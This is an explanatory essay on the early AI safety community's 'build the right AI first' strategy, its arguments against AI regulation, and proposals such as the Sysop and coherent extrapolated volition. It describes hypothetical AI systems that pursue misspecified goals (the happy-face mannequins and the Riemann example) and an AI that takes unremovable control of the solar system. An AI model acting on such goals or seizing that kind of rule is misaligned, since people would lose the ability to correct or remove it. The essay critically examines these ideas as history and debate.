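# Building the right AI first: why the AI safety community came late to governance

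## What was the plan to build the right AI first?

The AI safety community is a loose collection of researchers, institutes, funders and internet forums concerned with catastrophe from advanced artificial intelligence. It took shape around 2000, and for roughly its first fifteen years most of its members looked to engineering for protection and expected little from law. They worried about superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at nearly every intellectual task. They reasoned that somebody would eventually build one, so the most useful thing they could do was make sure the first one had good goals. It could then deal with any remaining dangers. Governments hardly figured in this plan, except as a possible obstacle.

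### The singularitarians and their institute

The people who began this work called themselves singularitarians, after the "Singularity", the point at which technology produces an intelligence greater than human intelligence. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University, gave a well-known early statement of the idea at a NASA-sponsored symposium. He said that humanity would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards (Vinge 1993, *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*).

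The singularitarians turned Vinge's forecast into a project. According to *Singularitarianism*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, the community's main forum, Mark Plus coined the word and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who became the community's most influential early thinker, then narrowed its meaning. In June 1999 Yudkowsky told a futurist mailing list that "the futurist sees possibilities and a Singularitarian sees goals" (Yudkowsky 1999). On 1 January 2000, aged twenty, he put two documents online that set out those goals.

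*The Singularitarian Principles* (Yudkowsky, 2000) reserved the name "singularitarian" for people who think it desirable to create a greater-than-human intelligence and who work towards it. Merely expecting a Singularity was no longer enough. Singularitarians also had to share the fate of everyone else, so a person who hoped to become the first superhuman mind and leave the rest of humanity behind did not qualify. A person who believed that the first group to develop AI would control the universe had to be willing to let a fellow singularitarian develop it.

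In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2000) proposed building a "seed AI", a program that starts out less intelligent than a human but can redesign itself to become slightly more intelligent, then use that gain to redesign itself again. He thought no private team could write one alone, so he wanted to release the core software as open source and grow an industry around it. Early versions would help programmers write and debug ordinary code. Companies would adopt them to save money, and their improvements would flow back into the project. A nonprofit institute would pay for the prototype and the last stage of development.

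He set the deadline at 2010, and preferred 2005, because he believed that humanity was in a race, at this stage against nanotechnology. He thought nanotechnology was the technology most likely to wipe out the human race, through war. His opening list of goals covers speed, computing hardware and a friendly public mood, but not the AI's own values.

Yudkowsky and two supporters, Brian and Sabine Atkins, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI) on 27 July 2000. It was renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in January 2013. In its own history, MIRI says the founders aimed to accelerate progress towards smarter-than-human AI. In a strategy update, MIRI (2024) says they did so because they assumed that greater intelligence entails greater morality. The assumption is more plausible if a mind can be right or wrong about ethics as it can about physics,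 since a smarter mind should then be right more often. On that view, the kindest thing to do is to build such a mind quickly.

### Goals that go wrong

That argument fails if a very intelligent agent can pursue a foolish goal as well as a wise one. People meet a small version of this problem every day, as when a parent tells a child that there must be no dirty dishes in the sink by six o'clock, and the child puts them, unwashed, in the cupboard. The child has followed the instruction literally without doing what the parent wanted. The damage is limited with a child, but it might not be with a machine that can outthink everyone in the house and has no reason to stop.

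The institute's first long treatment of this problem, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), appeared in June 2001. It used the term "Friendly AI" for systems that help people and do not harm them, from the point where they can make plans in the real world to any level beyond it. Yudkowsky considered a sceptic's example in which somebody asks an AI to solve the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics, and the AI converts the solar system into computing equipment, killing everyone. He replied that everybody who hears the story knows at once that the AI has behaved badly, so people have some complicated machinery for judging friendliness, and an AI that fully understood that machinery might need no crude safeguards. He wrote that a truly perfect Friendly AI would do the right thing even if all its programmers had been mistaken about what that was.

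"Alignment" is a later and broader name for the same technical problem of getting an AI's goals and behaviour to be what people intend. According to MIRI, the term came into use more than a decade after the institute began working on the subject.

Tax filings for 2000 to 2006 give the institute's purpose as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, a chronology that MIRI does not run. On paper, friendliness was part of the goal from the start, which is hard to reconcile with MIRI's account of founders who wanted speed and took morality for granted.

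Yudkowsky's recollections partly reconcile the two. In *My Naturalistic Awakening* (2008), he wrote that in 2001 he still thought of Friendly AI as a precaution, something to do "just to be sure", and was not yet convinced that a superintelligence could devote itself to something worthless. His writing from the time supports this. In the version of his *Principles* revised in April 2001, two months before *Creating Friendly AI*, he still marked as "probably true" the idea that superintelligent meant super-ethical.

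By his account, he changed his mind because of a plot device in a science-fiction story he was trying to write, a physical effect that forced the future into a narrow range of outcomes without thinking at all. He compared it with natural selection and human intelligence, and saw that all three steer the future towards some outcomes and away from others. Such a process would steer just as skilfully towards different outcomes if it had a different measure of what counts as a good one. He then looked back at an AI design he had drawn up in 1997 and concluded that, to the extent that it made sense, it would have wiped out humanity and turned everything within reach into general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run and stored energy with no use.

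Yudkowsky dates this realisation to late 2002 in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), and MIRI dates the institute's turn to alignment to around 2003. Both accounts are memories written down years later, and Yudkowsky says he is unsure of the order of events and even the year, so the evidence supports no date more precise than "about 2003".

### Why the right AI had to come first

The singularitarians thought good design was especially important because mistakes could not be corrected later. They expected a hard takeoff, a jump from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence too fast for anyone else to respond. The Singularity Institute's *Strategic Plan* (2011) argued that once machines are better than people at designing AI, they can improve their own intelligence, and each improvement makes the next one easier to find. *Creating Friendly AI* had also pointed out that a machine can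 add more hardware, and that transistors switch far faster than brain cells fire.

In *What I Think, If Not Why* (2008), Yudkowsky measured the speed of takeoff in computing steps. A processor running at two billion cycles a second gets through about 10<sup>15</sup> steps in a week and about 10<sup>19</sup> in a century. He argued that this is a narrow range on the scale of possible computations, so there is no particular reason for a takeoff to happen at a pace that suits human institutions. His argument would still hold if takeoff lasted two years. He also thought that the ordinary result would be an unfriendly AI, built by researchers with only a shallow understanding of what they had made. The economist Robin Hanson debated the speed of takeoff with him at length that same winter. Both relied mostly on analogy and arithmetic, since no AI in 2008 was close to redesigning itself.

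If takeoff is that fast, the first superintelligence decides what happens to everybody, and there is no second attempt. So the race continued after 2003, but the danger was now that another AI project, whose developers did not care about friendliness, might finish first.

Building AI right conflicts with building it first. Yudkowsky used to say that if a careful project paused to work on safety, careless ones would overtake it. He later called this reasoning a trap, because being the best available project doesn't help if that project also gets it wrong, and he resolved to go no further until he knew it was safe. A commenter on the 2008 post pointed out that solving friendliness would probably take longer than building the first powerful AI, so a team that solved friendliness before building was unlikely to come first. Another suggested that the careful team could finish its theory while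 a different team built the machine, and the two could then be combined, though this would require the other team to be willing to listen.

The obvious alternative is to hold the careless projects back by public decision. AI governance, as the field is now called, covers the laws, treaties, standards, institutions and norms that determine whether AI is built, who builds it, and how.

### Three claims in one

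The outlook that came out of these years holds that a technical solution is necessary, that it is sufficient, and that regulation is futile or harmful. These three claims need separate testing, because evidence against one may not count against the others.

Calling a technical solution necessary means that no law or off switch will protect people from a superintelligence unless somebody learns how to give it good goals. Yudkowsky argued for this in 2001 on the grounds that a designer cannot rely on the AI having limited intelligence or believing falsehoods, and should not assume that anyone can restrain it by force. The claim applies only if someone builds a superintelligence, so a world that gave up the technology for good would not need the solution. Hardly anyone in the community wanted to give it up for good. Even in 2024, while asking governments for a halt, MIRI wrote that it would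 be an enormous tragedy if humanity never developed superintelligence.

Sufficiency is the much bolder idea that once the right AI exists, it will settle the rest. *The Plan to Singularity* defined success as the existence of "at least one transhuman with enough power to prevent catastrophe", and expected the seed AI to improve until it could decide for itself what to do next. On this view, questions about who benefits, who rules and how to stop the next dangerous project could wait for a better mind. But even if alignment were solved, the outcome could still be bad. A company in a hurry might not use the solution, or a government might turn its perfectly obedient superintelligence on its rivals.

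If regulation is futile, trying it wastes some effort. If it is harmful, it slows down careful people and leaves reckless ones alone, so a responsible person ought to fight it. Yudkowsky took the more hostile view in 2000, when he advised singularitarians to oppose attempts to regulate AI development and to evade the rules if they passed. In *Creating Friendly AI*, he marked both regulation and relinquishment, the complete abandonment of a technology, with a minus sign.

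A person can hold any one of these beliefs without the others, and people have. In January 2000, Yudkowsky thought that building the machine would be enough and that regulators would only get in the way. But he saw no special problem in giving the machine good goals, because he expected good goals to come with intelligence. The belief that alignment is necessary came last, though it now looks like the foundation of the whole outlook.

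Bill Hibbard, an early critic of the institute, also wanted safe AI. In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, Hibbard (2003) called it a fundamental error to overlook the political process in creating safe AI. Later that month, Yudkowsky (2003) replied on a mailing list that Congress was dangerous because it could not understand how little it knew. By then he no longer believed that intelligent machines would naturally be good, but he still distrusted legislatures.

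MIRI's staff still think humanity has to solve alignment, but since changing its strategy the institute has put policy ahead of research, because it believes the research will not be finished in time unless governments intervene.

### A short timeline

Most of the dates below come from Timelines and from the two accounts by MIRI.

| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 2000 | Yudkowsky publishes *The Plan to Singularity* in January and founds SIAI with Brian and Sabine Atkins in July. |
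| 2001 | SIAI publishes *Creating Friendly AI* in June. |
| 2003 | SIAI turns, at about this time, from speeding up AI to the alignment problem. |
| 2008 | Yudkowsky and Hanson debate how sudden the arrival of superintelligence would be. |
| 2013 | SIAI becomes MIRI in January and in April announces a shift from public outreach to mathematical research on Friendly AI. |
| 2015 | Nate Soares takes over from Luke Muehlhauser as MIRI's executive director. |
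| 2018 | MIRI comes to the end of what its history describes as five years of work on the mathematical foundations of alignment. |
| 2020 | Soares reports in December that the research push MIRI began in 2017 has "largely failed". |
| 2023 | Yudkowsky calls in TIME for a worldwide moratorium on large training runs, and the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic sign a statement on the risk of extinction from AI. |
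| 2024 | MIRI announces in January that policy and communications will come before research. |
| 2026 | MIRI's stated position is that AI development should stop altogether until someone solves the alignment problem. |

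## Why did the first singularitarians think regulating AI would fail?

The early singularitarians had about half a dozen arguments against regulating AI. Some were about bans, which they expected somebody to break. Others were about safety rules, which they expected governments to get wrong or fail to enforce. Several of the arguments depend on their forecasts that computing would keep getting cheaper and that takeoff would be sudden.

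### Banning AI

The argument against bans is older than the singularitarian movement. Vinge (1993) wrote in *The Coming Technological Singularity* that progress towards superhuman intelligence would continue even if every government understood the threat and was "in deadly fear of it". He argued that each advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a law against such advances merely guarantees that someone else will get them first.

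Vinge applied the same reasoning to safety features. Eric Drexler, a writer on nanotechnology, had suggested confining superhuman machines or building rules into them. Vinge thought that a machine with rules strict enough to be safe would be less capable than one without them, so competition would favour the dangerous machine.

Vinge's argument that a ban would fail depends on a rival who can build a superintelligence and still wants to. A government that expected a superintelligence to destroy it would see no advantage in owning one, so it is odd that Vinge's terrified governments keep racing. His conclusion is more convincing if governments disagree about the danger, because a single optimist with enough resources could then defeat the ban.

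Seven years later, Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, argued that humanity should try anyway. *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) singled out genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics as dangerous because their products could copy themselves. A bomb blows up only once, he wrote, but one robot can become many. Building nuclear weapons had required rare materials and closely guarded information, whereas the new technologies would require only knowledge, so even small groups could cause mass destruction. He considered defensive shields but decided they would be at least as dangerous as the things they were meant to stop. The remaining option was to relinquish the technologies, which he hoped to do by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge.

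Joy's precedent was biological weapons. The United States gave them up unilaterally, reasoning that they were very hard to invent but easy to copy, so inventing them would eventually arm terrorists and hostile states. Treaties on biological and chemical weapons followed in 1972 and 1993. Joy wanted a similar inspection system on a much larger scale, along with an ethical code for scientists and a duty to blow the whistle.

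He admitted that this would be harder than monitoring nuclear weapons. Military and civilian nuclear work were reasonably easy to separate, and inspectors could measure the radioactivity from a test. Robotics and genetic engineering have large commercial markets, so inspectors would have to look inside ordinary companies, with some loss of privacy and trade secrecy.

One of Joy's critics, a co-founder of the futurist magazine Extropy, argued in *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* that policies such as global relinquishment were "obviously unrealistic". The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose forecasts had first alarmed Joy, also thought the technologies would inevitably arrive. But Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, still favoured regulation in the form of ethical guidelines and responsible oversight.

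In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky rejected Bill Joy's call to give up developing AI. He objected to Joy's constant use of the word "we". If "we" could decide not to develop AI, he wrote, "we" could more easily end world hunger or turn every nation into a liberal democracy. He thought that, at most, the United States and most other countries might adopt a policy against AI. Computing power would keep growing, putting AI within reach of noncompliant nations, then factions, then a lone hacker in a basement, until finally an AI might emerge by accident. He wanted to see the world give up nuclear weapons, which have few civilian uses, before he would believe it could retreat from computing.

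He also thought a ban on AI had to meet a higher standard than a ban on something like human cloning. Opponents of cloning get most of what they want if a public backlash keeps it rare, secretive and expensive. A ban on AI has to stop anyone from ever developing the technology, because one self-improving machine is enough to defeat the ban's purpose.

Joy and Yudkowsky both expected that small groups would soon be able to cause catastrophes. Joy thought this made a ban urgent, and Yudkowsky thought it would make a ban fail. They may both have been right. But a ban is more plausible if building a powerful AI takes enormous computing resources, because there are then few builders to watch. The leading AI systems have in fact come from companies with vast data centres, and lone hackers have not been serious competitors.

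Yudkowsky believed a failed ban would be worse than no ban. It would cripple academic discussion of Friendly AI, push projects out of public view and give the lead to countries or factions that cared less about friendliness. It would also slow AI research while chips kept improving, so the AI that eventually arrived would have more computing power for a sudden takeoff.

He illustrated the general mistake with invented figures. People in a panic, he wrote, may reject a definite 20% risk of extinction in favor of a 95% chance of facing a 90% risk and a supposed 5% chance of escaping altogether. The total risk of the option they prefer is 0.95 × 0.90, or about 86%, which is more than four times as high.

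The example can be turned into a test for any ban. Let *p* be the chance that the ban works, *f* the risk of extinction if it fails, and *b* the risk with no ban. If a successful ban removes the danger, the ban is the safer choice when

(1 − *p*) × *f* < *b*.

With Yudkowsky's figures of a 90% risk if a ban fails (*f*) and a 20% risk without a ban (*b*), a ban needs a better than 78% chance of working (*p*) to reduce the risk. If the risk without a ban is 80%, it needs only about 11%. The case against a ban therefore depends heavily on the risk without one, and by 2008 Yudkowsky thought that an unfriendly AI was the ordinary result. But in 2001 he had called relinquishment "implausible to the point of impossibility". If a ban has almost no chance of working, and failing makes things worse, it is a bad idea however high the risk without it.

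Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who hoped to build human-level AI as an open-source project, made a fuller case with Joel Pitt in 2012. They wrote about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with human-level ability across many kinds of task, as opposed to a "narrow" program that does one thing. They imagined an "AGI Sputnik moment", named after the Soviet satellite, when some achievement makes it obvious to the public and politicians that useful human-level AI is near. They asked whether a ban could work before or after that moment.

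Goertzel and Pitt argued that after the Sputnik moment, the benefits of AI would be so obvious that some nations would press on whatever the others did. The technology would advance faster than diplomats could negotiate, and a secret AI project would be harder to detect than a nuclear test. If countries systematically broke a ban, the work would move from cooperative nations to "rogue nations". They thought there might be time to set up treaties like those on nuclear weapons, but only if the Sputnik moment turned out to be largely an illusion and serious technical obstacles slowed the work.

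Before the Sputnik moment, regulators would struggle to decide what to ban. Search engines, trading programs and military logistics all used narrow AI, and nobody was going to give them up. Goertzel and Pitt asked how a regulator would stop a hedge fund programmer from replacing an approved formula with more effective machine-learning code. Nobody could say when a call-centre chatbot becomes a step towards a dangerous AGI, either. A workshop of about a dozen AGI experts had recently tried to devise tests for progress towards AGI without reaching a definite conclusion.

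The first singularitarians struggled to find a case in which an advanced economy had held back a vaguely defined, profitable and widely used technology because of speculative long-term risks. Nuclear power came closest, but its economic benefits were modest by comparison, it was confined to one industry, it was easy to define, and its dangers were immediate.

This argument is stronger than the one about the lone hacker because it would hold even if AI were expensive and improved gradually. It depends only on nations being rivals and on the line between harmless and dangerous software being blurry. But a regulator who can't define intelligence may still be able to count computers, and someone had already proposed this by 2012.

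### Telling people how to build it

A government could allow AI on condition that it was built safely. Yudkowsky expected lawmakers to choose rules that sounded safe but were wrong. The obvious candidates were rules like Isaac Asimov's Laws of Robotics, which in his stories forbid robots to harm people. Every proposal Yudkowsky had heard for a compulsory design feature asked for something "unbreakable", "nontamperable" or "absolute". He thought people found such words reassuring because they pictured an AI as a prisoner that naturally wants to dominate and so needs strong locks.

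In Yudkowsky's theory, an AI that can rewrite itself has to want to stay friendly, because "if the AI stops wanting to be Friendly, you've already lost." He compared a well-designed AI to Gandhi, who could have chosen evil but didn't want to. He thought the AI needed to be able to change its own goals so that it could find and correct its programmers' mistakes, but a legislator trying to restrict the AI would see that ability as a loophole.

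Yudkowsky did not rule out that Congress could learn to judge theories of friendliness, but he wanted to see it happen before anyone made plans that relied on it. His argument depends on legislators being poor judges of such theories and on him being a good one. If nobody has a working theory of friendliness, as he later came to believe of the field as a whole, then Congress should not write one into law, and nobody should be building a superintelligence either.

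He preferred to rely on the researchers. The most advanced projects would have the brightest people, he wrote, who were the most likely to handle friendliness well. He conceded that even a review board whose members understood less than the average researcher could do some good if at least one of the leading projects was less competent than the board. But he worried about what the board would do to all the others, and he had little faith in committees of distinguished but elderly scientists.

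Yudkowsky's trust in the leading AI projects makes sense only while talent determines who leads. If a mediocre team can win by buying more computers, the leading project may not have the best people. He knew this in 2003, when he told Hibbard that the largest computers were dangerous because people who did not understand what they were doing might "brute-force AI" with enough computing power. He argued against bans by forecasting that computing would keep getting cheaper, but that forecast also weakens his reason for leaving the leading projects alone.

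Even if the theory were right, rules based on it would be hard to enforce. The Foresight Institute, which studied nanotechnology, recommended that self-replicating devices carry their blueprints in encrypted form, so that any copying error would scramble them. An inspector can check for that fairly easily, and with more effort could check whether an AI project had included certain features of a Friendly design. But no inspector could tell whether the programmers had deceived themselves when they explained their moral reasons to the AI, and Yudkowsky thought such self-deception mattered too.

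He compared such a law to one requiring programmers to write modular code, meaning code divided into self-contained parts. Programmers who understand the idea will try to do this without a law, and the law would only get the others to write code that looks modular. He did not believe anyone could write a law that would guarantee a Friendly AI if people followed it and that also let a court verify whether they had.

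This argument holds even if all his other premises are false. It would still be hard to judge a machine's values by inspecting its design if computing were expensive, takeoff were slow and Congress understood computer science. But few laws guarantee anything. Car safety rules reduce deaths without eliminating them, and a rule that made disaster less likely might be well worth having. The argument also applies mainly to rules about how to build an AI. Checking that nobody has built one above a certain size is probably easier.

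Yudkowsky also expected to improve his theory with time, and he thought that once politics entered the subject, people would win disputes through influence instead of argument. He also distrusted the principle "I have a bright idea, so give me power over others", which stops working as soon as someone else says the same thing. A critic could make the same objection to a small institute that planned to build a superintelligence on everyone's behalf.

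He recommended "selective support", which meant choosing the technology you want to arrive first and helping it along. A campaign for regulation achieves nothing until it has enough political power to pass a law, while each extra researcher or donor does a little good immediately. That was an advantage for the Singularity Institute, which was small and had no political influence. But speeding up a careful project stops a careless one only if the careful project finishes first.

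### The argument with Hibbard

Hibbard argued in his critique of May 2003 that the wealthy organisations that owned the five-billion-dollar computers, rather than the researchers who had the ideas, would decide what the first powerful AIs valued. He expected corporations to build AIs that valued profit, and governments to build ones that valued political and military power. He thought only a strong public movement, backed by an agency that monitored AI development and enforced the rules, could make these organisations protect everyone's interests. He modelled this on the movements that had forced companies to make safer cars and stop polluting.

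Yudkowsky replied the next day that few people want to destroy the world on purpose and that the danger was an accident. He thought there was nothing to fight over if the AI was built properly. He then listed six beliefs that he thought Hibbard's politics took for granted, and said that he disagreed with all of them:

1. AIs are powerful tools that amplify their users' short-term goals, like any other technology.
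2. An AI's power is proportional to the computing resources behind it, and everyone has access to roughly the same theory and type of AI.
3. There is no self-improving seed AI, no hard takeoff and no "first" AI. AIs enter existing society a bit at a time, as everyone's technology improves at about the same rate.
4. Anyone can make an AI that does anything, because giving an AI a morality is an easy problem with reliable solutions that people can understand.
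5. Government workers can look at an AI's design and tell what its morality does and whether it is safe.
6. Some design choices matter to society, officials can understand them, and the public's conflict of interest with the builders over them matters more than the builders' greater competence.

The list shows that Yudkowsky's opposition to regulation came much more from his picture of AI than from a general dislike of government. His expectation of a hard takeoff mattered most. He wrote that if a program had major social effects and powerful owners but no capacity for rapid self-improvement, he might "write it off as ordinary politics". He wasn't worried about that kind of AI, and he did not claim that regulating it would be futile.

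He said he could imagine rules so simple that someone who did not understand intelligence could follow them and be safe, but he could not write them. He thought any guidelines he wrote would protect a project only if its researchers already understood enough to write them themselves. He saw no chance of forcing Friendly AI on a builder who opposed it.

Goertzel, who was on the same mailing list, thought the main disagreement was about takeoff speed. Regulation and careful peer review might be relevant if AI arrived gradually, but probably not if it came from one sudden breakthrough. He expected something in between, which did not reassure him. Hibbard agreed that regulation would be too late if the singularity came too fast for governments to act. But he expected years or even decades to pass between the first intelligent machines and the singularity, because the machines would need a lot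 of experience before their intelligence matured.

Hibbard also agreed with Yudkowsky that prohibition was technically impossible. He thought unregulated AI would almost certainly be unsafe, and that it was politically impossible because frightened voters would no more accept it than unregulated nuclear power. That left regulation as "the best choice among a set of bad alternatives". He did not want it immediately, since it would only get in the way while nobody was close to building real intelligence.

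He answered the claim that officials were too stupid to understand AI designs by saying that the government had employed the people who worked on the Manhattan Project, and that designers should have to prove their designs safe. He answered the claim that outlaws would overtake law-abiding projects by saying that outlaws would have to hide their computers and staff, while a government project could draw on a federal budget of about $2.3 trillion. He had less to say about countries that refused to regulate. He called this "a disturbing problem" and hoped that democracies would be richer, more numerous and better at cooperating by then.

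Yudkowsky had a standard challenge for people who wanted regulation, and he said nobody had ever met it. He asked Hibbard to "name one specific regulation, in enough detail to make it enforceable", that would improve the chances of a safe singularity if a government tried to enforce it. Three days later, Hibbard sent him one, after warning that he had no practical experience of politics, regulation or law enforcement.

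His rule covered any machine that learns and can perform at least *N* mathematical operations per second, with *N* set at perhaps 10<sup>15</sup>. Such a machine had to have human happiness as its only initial goal. A separate program, trained by experts in human behaviour, would recognise happiness from people's faces, voices and body language. Developers could apply for exemptions, subject to inspection, for harmless learning programs that needed more computing power.

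Hibbard described enforcement in more detail. In his strict version, only a government project could build learning machines above the threshold. There are few chip factories, so he proposed controlling AI through them. Every chip with more than a thousandth or a ten-thousandth of the threshold capacity would contain a mechanism to detect when it was part of a large cluster working on a single problem. The chip would then shut down unless the cluster had an inspection certificate. If the threshold *N* is 10<sup>15</sup>, this applies to chips above about 10<sup>12</sup> or 10<sup>11</sup> operations per second. Police would recruit informers among AI designers, and treaties would set up an international inspectorate modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. A looser version would license private projects and place inspectors in their design teams.

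Yudkowsky objected that an AI with the goal of seeing happy faces could achieve it with a drug that made everybody euphoric, or with "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins". It would seem to behave well until it had the physical power to replace people with mannequins. Hibbard's reply began from the idea that an intelligent system uses a model of the world to predict the long-term effects of its actions. But good prediction does not help if the goal is wrong, because a machine that foresees the mannequins and counts them as happy people will make them.

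Yudkowsky wrote that democracy has "known bugs", which would be fatal in a singularity, and that Hibbard had just demonstrated one of them with his draft. He had some grounds for this, since Hibbard, an intelligent and well-meaning expert, had written exactly the kind of appealing but dangerous rule that *Creating Friendly AI* predicted.

His objection does not apply to the other half of the proposal, however. The limit on computing power, the controls on chips and the inspectors do not require a theory of friendliness, only a belief that nobody should build machines above the limit without permission. Twenty years later, Yudkowsky himself asked for something close to this half when he called for a worldwide moratorium on large training runs.

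Hibbard listed several weaknesses in the controls. A new kind of computer might put enormous computing power in the hands of anyone with $100 million. Goertzel's Novamente project might reach human-level intelligence with only 10<sup>11</sup> operations per second, far below the threshold. Saddam Hussein might buy a million PlayStation 2 consoles and hire some AI designers. In all three cases, dangerous computing becomes cheap or easy to get, so the dispute again depended on the hardware forecast that had divided Joy and Yudkowsky. Neither Hibbard nor Yudkowsky could have known in 2003 how much computing an AI would need.

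The exchange ended with Hibbard accusing the institute, on his web page, of contempt for the democratic process and the general public, and comparing it with the Marxists he had debated in the 1960s and 1970s. Three years later, in *the Singularity Summit and regulation of AI*, Hibbard (2006) complained that the Singularity Summit had no speaker in favour of regulation. The same day, he sent in *a question for Eliezer Yudkowsky*, asking whether the institute intended to build AI before anyone else and take over the world before governments could react. If it didn't, he wanted to know how anyone would enforce its design without government action.

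## How was a Friendly AI supposed to take the place of politics?

In 2006, Hibbard asked how anyone could enforce a safe design without a government. Yudkowsky had already suggested in *Creating Friendly AI* (2001) that the AI itself would do the enforcing. Once it existed, it would keep the peace, protect people from one another and share out property, so nobody would need to negotiate a treaty first. That left open how one AI could be fair to billions of people who disagree.

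### An operating system for the solar system

Yudkowsky called the first Friendly AI to pass human level the "Transition Guide". He thought it would probably turn itself into a "Sysop", a term for the person who runs a computer system. He defined the Sysop as "a living peace treaty with the power to enforce itself". It would control the matter in the solar system much as an operating system controls a computer and decides what each program may do.

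The AI would invent nanotechnology as quickly as it could, use it to become the Sysop, and spread tiny machines across the Earth. Everybody could then stay on Earth or move their mind into a computer, with a six-billionth share of the solar system to live on. People would rarely notice the Sysop. They could do what they liked with their own share, but anyone who tried to turn theirs into a laser aimed at your house would get something like an "illegal operation" error. Because a mind in a computer can copy itself so fast that its descendants might be destitute within seconds, Yudkowsky suggested that anyone creating a new citizen should have to give it enough computing power to live on.

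Yudkowsky came to the idea of a single ruler through *Diaspora*, a novel by Greg Egan in which most people live as software in independent communities called polises. The polises are at peace, but he couldn't see why they would stay that way. If weapons beat defences, one aggressive AI will sooner or later swallow every community that has no superintelligence to defend it. He compared this to turning over playing cards until the ace of spades comes up. If each new AI had a 1% chance of being an aggressor, the chance of getting through a hundred of them safely would be 37%, and the chance of getting through five hundred would be less than 1%. If defences beat weapons, the ruler of a sealed polis could create trillions of people to torture, and nobody could get in to stop it.

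A single authority would prevent both. But the peaceful AIs in the card game might also jointly inspect the newcomers, which would amount to a treaty.

Yudkowsky answered the worry that absolute power corrupts by arguing that it corrupts humans because evolution rewarded ancestors who abused power. He saw no reason to expect the same of minds in general. He also argued that committees are often more trustworthy than individuals because other people see through one person's self-serving excuses, so an AI that made no such excuses would not need a committee. This is a good reply to the claim that any powerful AI must become a tyrant, but it is weaker against the worry that an AI could make honest mistakes, which a second opinion also helps to catch.

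He added that the AI, not the programmers, would decide whether there should be a Sysop at all. If it is unsafe for all of humanity to depend on a single system, he argued, that is a fact about the world, and a Friendly AI would discover it and leave humanity with many independent civilisations.

In *What is a Singleton?*, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) defined a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy, and it effectively controls the main features of its territory, including taxation. A Sysop would qualify, as would a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or even a moral code that spread everywhere because its followers favoured one another.

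Any singleton can solve global coordination problems. Rival states may each have good reason to join an arms race that all of them would rather avoid, and Bostrom feared that competing space colonists might similarly burn up the resources they were racing to claim. A singleton could stop both. But a world republic is also a singleton, so a person can accept that the world needs one and still want to create it through politics.

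Bostrom also wrote that a singleton would remove the outside pressures on bad government. A badly run country falls behind its neighbours, its people emigrate, other states may invade, and reformers can point to somewhere better. A singleton would face none of this because there would be no other states. With good enough surveillance, a bad one might last for ever. He still thought a singleton would more likely than not form eventually.

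### Whose values?

An AI that rules and can't be removed needs values that nearly everyone can accept. In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky divided a person into three layers: the mental machinery that practically all humans share, abilities that vary along a bell curve, and personal beliefs and opinions. He wanted the AI to ignore the personal layer, which contains most of the programmers' own morality, and work from the other two by superposing all human minds and looking for the patterns that stand out.

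He expected the selfish wishes of six billion people to cancel out, because each selfish person wants a different person to benefit. Wishes for kindness or fairness would add up, as light waves do in a laser, because they point in the same direction.

Yudkowsky's example was two children with a candy bar. The boy wants all of it, and the girl wants to split it evenly. Giving the boy three quarters would be a compromise, but not a fair one. He thought some judgments of fairness were basic enough to settle by majority. If 95% of humanity thinks an even split is fair, the other 5%, who each think they deserve the whole solar system, do not change the result.

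The cancelling works less well for hatred. If ninety people hate the same ten, the ten hating them back does not cancel that hatred. Yudkowsky later argued that hatreds between hostile peoples would cancel while a Gandhi's love for everybody would add up. But his examples were pairs of enemies such as India and Pakistan, and a small minority that most people dislike is a harder case.

He also set a condition that he called "normative political feasibility". The most that any individual could gain or lose from the choices left open after the superposition had to be tiny compared with what everybody gained. Otherwise, the effects of those choices had to be so unpredictable that nobody knew which one to fight for.

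Some simple algebra shows why this might keep the peace. Let *B* be what a person gains from any Friendly AI, and *d* the extra they would get if every remaining choice went their way. Suppose that fighting over those choices adds a probability *q* of a disaster in which they get nothing. Even someone certain to win the fight should start it only if

(1 − *q*) × *d* > *q* × *B*.

If *d* is a thousandth of *B*, an added risk of one in a thousand is enough to make the fight a bad bet. This argument is persuasive to people who want long life and plenty of space. It is less persuasive to someone who wants to rule other people, or who cannot bear blasphemy anywhere in the universe, because for them *d* might be larger than *B*.

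In his 2003 reply to Hibbard, Yudkowsky wrote, "There is nothing to fight over." His argument started from moral progress. In 1900, women could not vote in most of the United States, and he thought people of 2003 would almost certainly look like barbarians to their descendants. He argued that it would be wrong for any civilisation to fix its morality in place for the next billion years, so the AI had to be able to improve morally, as people do, and to represent the whole species. A builder who accepted that standard would have no settings to adjust that would predictably favour one group.

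He thought builders who rejected it would fail anyway. Anyone able to give an AI a chosen set of values could give it representative ones. Without that ability, builders would not get the values they asked for, and the AI would probably kill them along with everybody else. People quarrelling over the AI's values were "simply fighting over who gets to commit suicide".

This is a strong argument against racing to build an AI that nobody can control, but not against politics. If the first builders are likely to destroy the world by accident, there is a lot to fight over, starting with whether to let them build it.

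### What people would want if they knew more

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) developed the superposition into a more detailed proposal. It begins with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and has to choose between two boxes. Fred asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. A friend who knows this and hands him box A has done what he asked without helping him. Yudkowsky used the word "volition" for the sense in which Fred wants box B.

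Coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, does for everybody and every question what the friend should do for Fred. Yudkowsky described the idea in what he called poetic terms and left the method open, but his description comes to roughly this:

1. The AI models each living person in enough detail to predict how their opinions would change.
2. It works out what they would want if they knew the relevant facts and had much longer to think.
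3. It adjusts the result towards the person they wish they were, leaving out desires they would not want it to count.
4. It models them growing up together, since people change one another's minds.
5. It checks how far to trust each prediction. A wish counts for less if it is uncertain or contradicts itself, or if the person's present self could not understand it.
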